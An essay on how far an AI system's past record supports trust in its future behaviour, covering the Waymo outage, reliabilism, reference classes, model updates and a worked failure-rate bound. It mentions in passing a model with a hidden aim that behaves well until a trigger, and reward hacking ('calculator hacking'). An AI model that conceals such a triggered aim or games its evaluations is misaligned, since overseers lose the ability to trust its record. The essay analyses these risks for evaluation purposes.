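On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point and that Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo says this procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service.

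A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as certain roads, speeds and types of weather. A domain might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow. Setting these limits reduces what the developer has to test, and the car can stop or hand over control when it leaves the domain.

Waymo had designed a response to dark traffic lights, so each light was a familiar kind of input. But the number of cars encountering dark lights at the same time was new. A domain that describes a single car's surroundings would not reveal this problem, and neither would a detector that examines one input at a time.

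In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car needs remote help 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about eight need it at any moment, and 20 assistants are enough about 99.99% of the time. Then a power cut knocks out traffic lights, and 200 cars need help at once. If each request takes a minute, the last cars wait nine minutes, and any car that reaches another unlit traffic light may rejoin the queue.

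Dependence between cases also weakens the record as evidence. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, then for estimating a failure rate, n cases are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between crossings is only 0.01, 7,000 crossings in one outage provide about as much evidence as 99 independent ones. Similarly, every copy of a retinal grader makes the same mistake on the same photograph, so running it at 45 sites does not provide 45 independent safeguards.

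In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if a company manages each car as though it were independent. He calls for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections.

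### The argument for trusting an opaque model

Neither case shows that people should ignore past records. People rely on many devices they don't understand because those devices have worked before. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the examples of doctors who use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who stop checking their pulse as they learn to trust a pacemaker.

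The philosophical theory behind this attitude is *reliabilism*. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, traces it to Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it has a high probability of producing true beliefs. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true beliefs.
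2. Accepting the outputs of an accurate model is such a process.
3. A doctor who accepts those outputs therefore has a justified belief, even if nobody can explain how the model works.

The argument for trusting a model's record is strongest when the record is long and the model will keep doing the same work. It does not require an explanation that a doctor may be unable to check. But the record covers only past cases, and the doctor needs the model to be accurate on future ones. Vandenburgh notes that defenders of the theory recognize this gap and ask that the model be reliable where people will use it, rather than on a curated test set.

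### Which cases the reliability covers

A more basic objection is that reliability is always relative to some set of cases, which philosophers call a *reference class*. Suppose a retinal grader is correct for 97% of all patients, 99% of patients at one clinic and 90% of patients over 60. A 65-year-old patient at that clinic belongs to all three groups, so the record gives three different figures for her.

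Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses this problem to argue against the proposal that doctors should follow whichever is more reliable, their own judgment or the model's. The model may be more reliable across the whole population while the doctor is more reliable in the local community, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason to compare them at one level rather than another.

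Using the narrowest possible group does not solve the problem, because narrow groups contain few cases. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient has cataracts, define 1,048,576 groups. A record of 600,000 patients would leave more than 40% of those groups empty.

The objection works against any claim that a model is reliable in general, but it does not defeat reliabilism, because some ways of grouping past cases are better than others for a given purpose. If specialists know that cataracts affect image quality and the patient's birthday does not, they have a reason to separate the record by whether patients had cataracts. That reason comes from knowledge of eyes and cameras, not from counting past successes.

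Shen proposes that users state the task and the distribution of data on which they want to trust a model. If they have plenty of samples from that distribution, they can estimate performance directly; otherwise, they have to infer it from tests on other data. Stating the distribution makes the choice of reference class explicit, but users still have to decide which class to use.

### Correct answers that could easily have been wrong

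Vandenburgh thinks reliability is not enough for trust, even over a suitable group, because users should be able to *know* that a model's output is correct. On a common view, a person knows something only if their belief is *safe*, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which they would hold it.

One of Vandenburgh's examples is a model that detects COVID-19 but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. Where SARS is very rare, the model's alarms can be reliable and safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct alarm is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the model would have given the same answer. Vandenburgh compares this with Goldman's story of a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and so is right only by luck.

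This account explains well why a model can stop deserving trust when it moves to another hospital, even though neither the model nor the individual patient is unusual. Its standard is also realistic, since Vandenburgh requires robustness to the shifts that people can expect in use and accepts that clever adversaries could fool almost any source of belief.

The account is harder to apply because it still requires an estimate of future inputs. Vandenburgh suggests counting a situation as similar when it is probable enough given the model's output, so a hospital would need to know how common SARS will be among its own patients. Knowledge is also a stricter standard than many decisions need. For example, a clinic can reasonably act on a screening alarm that is probably false, because the next step is another examination.

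### What an update does to a record

A record belongs to a particular version of a model. Hatherley describes how one hospital's system may change over time, or two hospitals may start with the same system and update their copies on different data. In either case, a doctor can enter the same details for two patients and get different diagnoses. He calls it *update opacity* when experts cannot say why the new version answers differently.

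A new version of a model can score higher overall and still fail on cases that the old version handled correctly. Suppose the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 test cases, and the new one is right on 920. The *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If it is 95%, the new version gets 45 of those 900 cases wrong. A doctor who had learned to trust the model on those 45 cases would now be wrong to do so. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people and models working together until the users adjusted.

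Testing an updated model alone can miss problems that arise when doctors use it. The remedy is to test doctors and the model together, which is possible even if nobody can explain the update. For a system that acts without a doctor's judgement, its accuracy on new cases matters more than whether anyone understands the change.

Part of the old record can also survive an update. The new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two disagree, so on any set of inputs:

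new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of answers that changed

If the old error rate was at most 0.1% and the update changed 0.2% of the answers, the new error rate is at most 0.3%. Measuring the changes requires stored inputs but no new labels.

### Evidence from inside the model

Understanding how a system works could justify trusting it on inputs unlike those in its record. A thousand correct sums are weak evidence that a calculator can add numbers longer than those tested, but an engineer who has checked the adding circuit can show that it works for every number the circuit can hold. If researchers understood a diagnostic network equally well, they might be able to predict its output for a scan unlike any it had processed.

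Whether future inputs resemble past ones could matter most for a model with a hidden aim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will behave well only until it meets some trigger. If the trigger has never occurred, the record would look the same whether or not they are right. Their estimate should therefore still be 5% after 600,000 clean uses, and only another kind of evidence could change it.

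Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect hidden aims, but reject the idea that understanding the internals should decide whether people may use the model. Society licenses surgeons without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, and relies on examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI. They would approve a system only for one stated use, and only if outsiders can check its outputs, someone monitors it, and there is a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval.

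Tying approval to one use is the strongest part of the proposal. The proposal cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve another correctly. A good record on the other tasks would have been a poor reason to trust the AI on that one.

The proposal is less helpful for judging resemblance. It includes a question about what share of real use falls inside the approved domain but sets no minimum. Also, a photograph from a new camera may fall inside the domain "retinal screening" but be unlike anything in the record.

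Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a model does not mean being able to control it. In one clinical experiment, they report a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its outputs dealt with them. This is a good reason not to treat inspection as sufficient. But a hospital that found a hidden aim in a model could benefit without repairing the model, by declining to use it.

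For now, methods of inspecting a model also have limits. Hatherley notes that some explanation tools produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Vandenburgh describes a simple formula that uses an irrelevant input but always gives the right answer, so a suspicious explanation does not prove that a model will fail. He also describes a better use of such tools, which is to suggest new tests. After explanation tools showed that a COVID-19 detector was using irrelevant backgrounds, DeGrave and colleagues combined those backgrounds with healthy lungs in new test images, and the detector did worse on them.

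### Conditions for carrying a record forward

To see what a record needs in order to support a forecast, extend the earlier worst-case limit to several familiar groups. Let s be a group's share of future inputs and u the upper limit on its failure rate. Let m be the share of future inputs that are of a new kind and that the system answers instead of refusing. In the worst case:

future failure rate ≤ sum of (s × u) over the familiar groups + m

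The limits u apply only to the version of the system that produced the record. After an update, the developer has to either add the share of answers that changed in each group to that group's limit or test the new version.

The shares s are predictable only if the source of inputs is stable or the developer knows how it will change. Comparing batches of inputs helps, and so does asking which cameras a clinic has ordered or which customers a company is about to sign up.

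Each important group needs enough checked cases of its own. If n checked cases from one group contain no failures, then by the rule of three the developer can be 95% confident that the group's failure rate is below about 3/n. To be 95% confident in the limits for ten groups at once, the developer has to replace the 3 with about 5.3.

Letting the system refuse unusual inputs keeps m small, as long as refusing is safe. Stopping in a traffic lane, for example, is not a safe way for a car to refuse, and Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. The people who handle refusals also need enough capacity to deal with many at once.

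Fresh labels make it possible to test whether the limits still hold, but such checks take work. KFF Health News reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time to audit two models.

Finally, the harm from a first failure has to be tolerable, because the upper limit on the failure rate is never zero. Whether it is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does and how many can occur before anyone notices.

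### Making the estimate

These conditions lead to a procedure:

1. Define the failure, the future use and the period. "Severe disease without a referral at these clinics next year" is specific enough.
2. Count the past cases in which the same version did the same job and someone checked the result. Reduce the count if many cases came from the same user or event.
3. Group the cases by features that specialists expect to affect performance, and calculate a limit for each group.
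4. Estimate each group's future share from recent inputs and known plans.
5. Estimate how many inputs will be of a new kind and how many of those the system will refuse. Count the rest as failures until tests justify a lower figure.
6. Add up the limit, then multiply it by the number of uses likely to occur before someone detects a problem. Consider separately what would happen if every copy failed on the same day.
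7. If the result is acceptable, start or continue the use, label random cases on a fixed schedule, and decide in advance what result would stop it. Repeat the estimate after each update.

A developer who cannot complete step 5 can still use the system where errors do little harm and are easy to correct, but should not present its past record as a limit on future failures.

### Two systems with 600,000 uses

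Suppose a retinal grader and a general assistant have each been used 600,000 times. The grader's record resembles ARDA's in Tamil Nadu, with no missed referrals in 146 checked severe cases. The other figures are invented. The assistant's developer has graded 3,000 random replies from different users and found no serious errors. Next year, 2% of the grader's severe cases will come from a new camera, and the grader's quality check will reject half of those photographs. For the assistant, 5% of requests will come from schools using it for the first time, and it will answer all of them.

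| | Retinal grader | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Past uses | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Checked cases that count | 146 | 3,000 |
| Limit if nothing changes | 2.1% of severe cases | 0.1% of replies |
| Limit with the new inputs, in the worst case | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Clean tests on the new inputs | 60 severe cases | 300 requests |
| Limit after those tests | 2.1% | 0.15% |

The calculation leaves out the number of past uses because nobody knows how most of them turned out. The two percentages measure different failures, so the table does not show that the assistant is safer. Each limit from tests has 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence in the last row is only about 90%.

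A modest number of tests greatly lowers the worst-case limit for both systems, as long as someone knows what to test. The clinic knows to test the camera because it is buying it. It would need about 1,600 gradable photographs to find 60 severe cases. The assistant's developer may know about the schools but not about a new use that customers discover. If such a use made up another 2% of requests, the worst-case limit would rise to about 2.1%.

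The systems differ more when their developers need results for separate groups. Three cameras, two age bands and two pupil states make 12 combinations, so an even division of 600,000 photographs would provide 50,000 for each. If the assistant's requests fall into 10,000 types, an even division would provide 60 of each. If the developer checked all 60 requests of one type and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for that type would still be 5%.

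An update also invalidates more of the assistant's record than of the grader's. The grader's developer can run the new version on the stored photographs, and specialists need to examine only the patients it would no longer refer. An assistant's new version will word almost every reply differently, so its developer has to grade a new sample. Replaying old conversations gives an early forecast, but if that forecast were 10 serious errors per 100,000 replies and were as far off as OpenAI's was for calculator hacking, the real rate would be near 210.

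The grader's record would justify continued use of the same version, with the same cameras and similar patients, if the programme accepts that the grader may miss up to about 2% of severe cases. The grader still needs better monitoring. At 300 patients a day, about 11 a day would have severe disease. If sensitivity fell to 90% and quarterly samples took eight months to reveal the drop, the grader would miss about 270 severe cases over that period.

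The assistant's record would justify using the same version for similar requests whose answers people can check, such as drafting a letter. It would not justify relying on one unusual medical or legal answer, because the 0.1% limit is an average over all requests. It also would not justify letting the assistant delete files or send payments, because those actions did not occur in the record and the user may be unable to reverse the first mistake.
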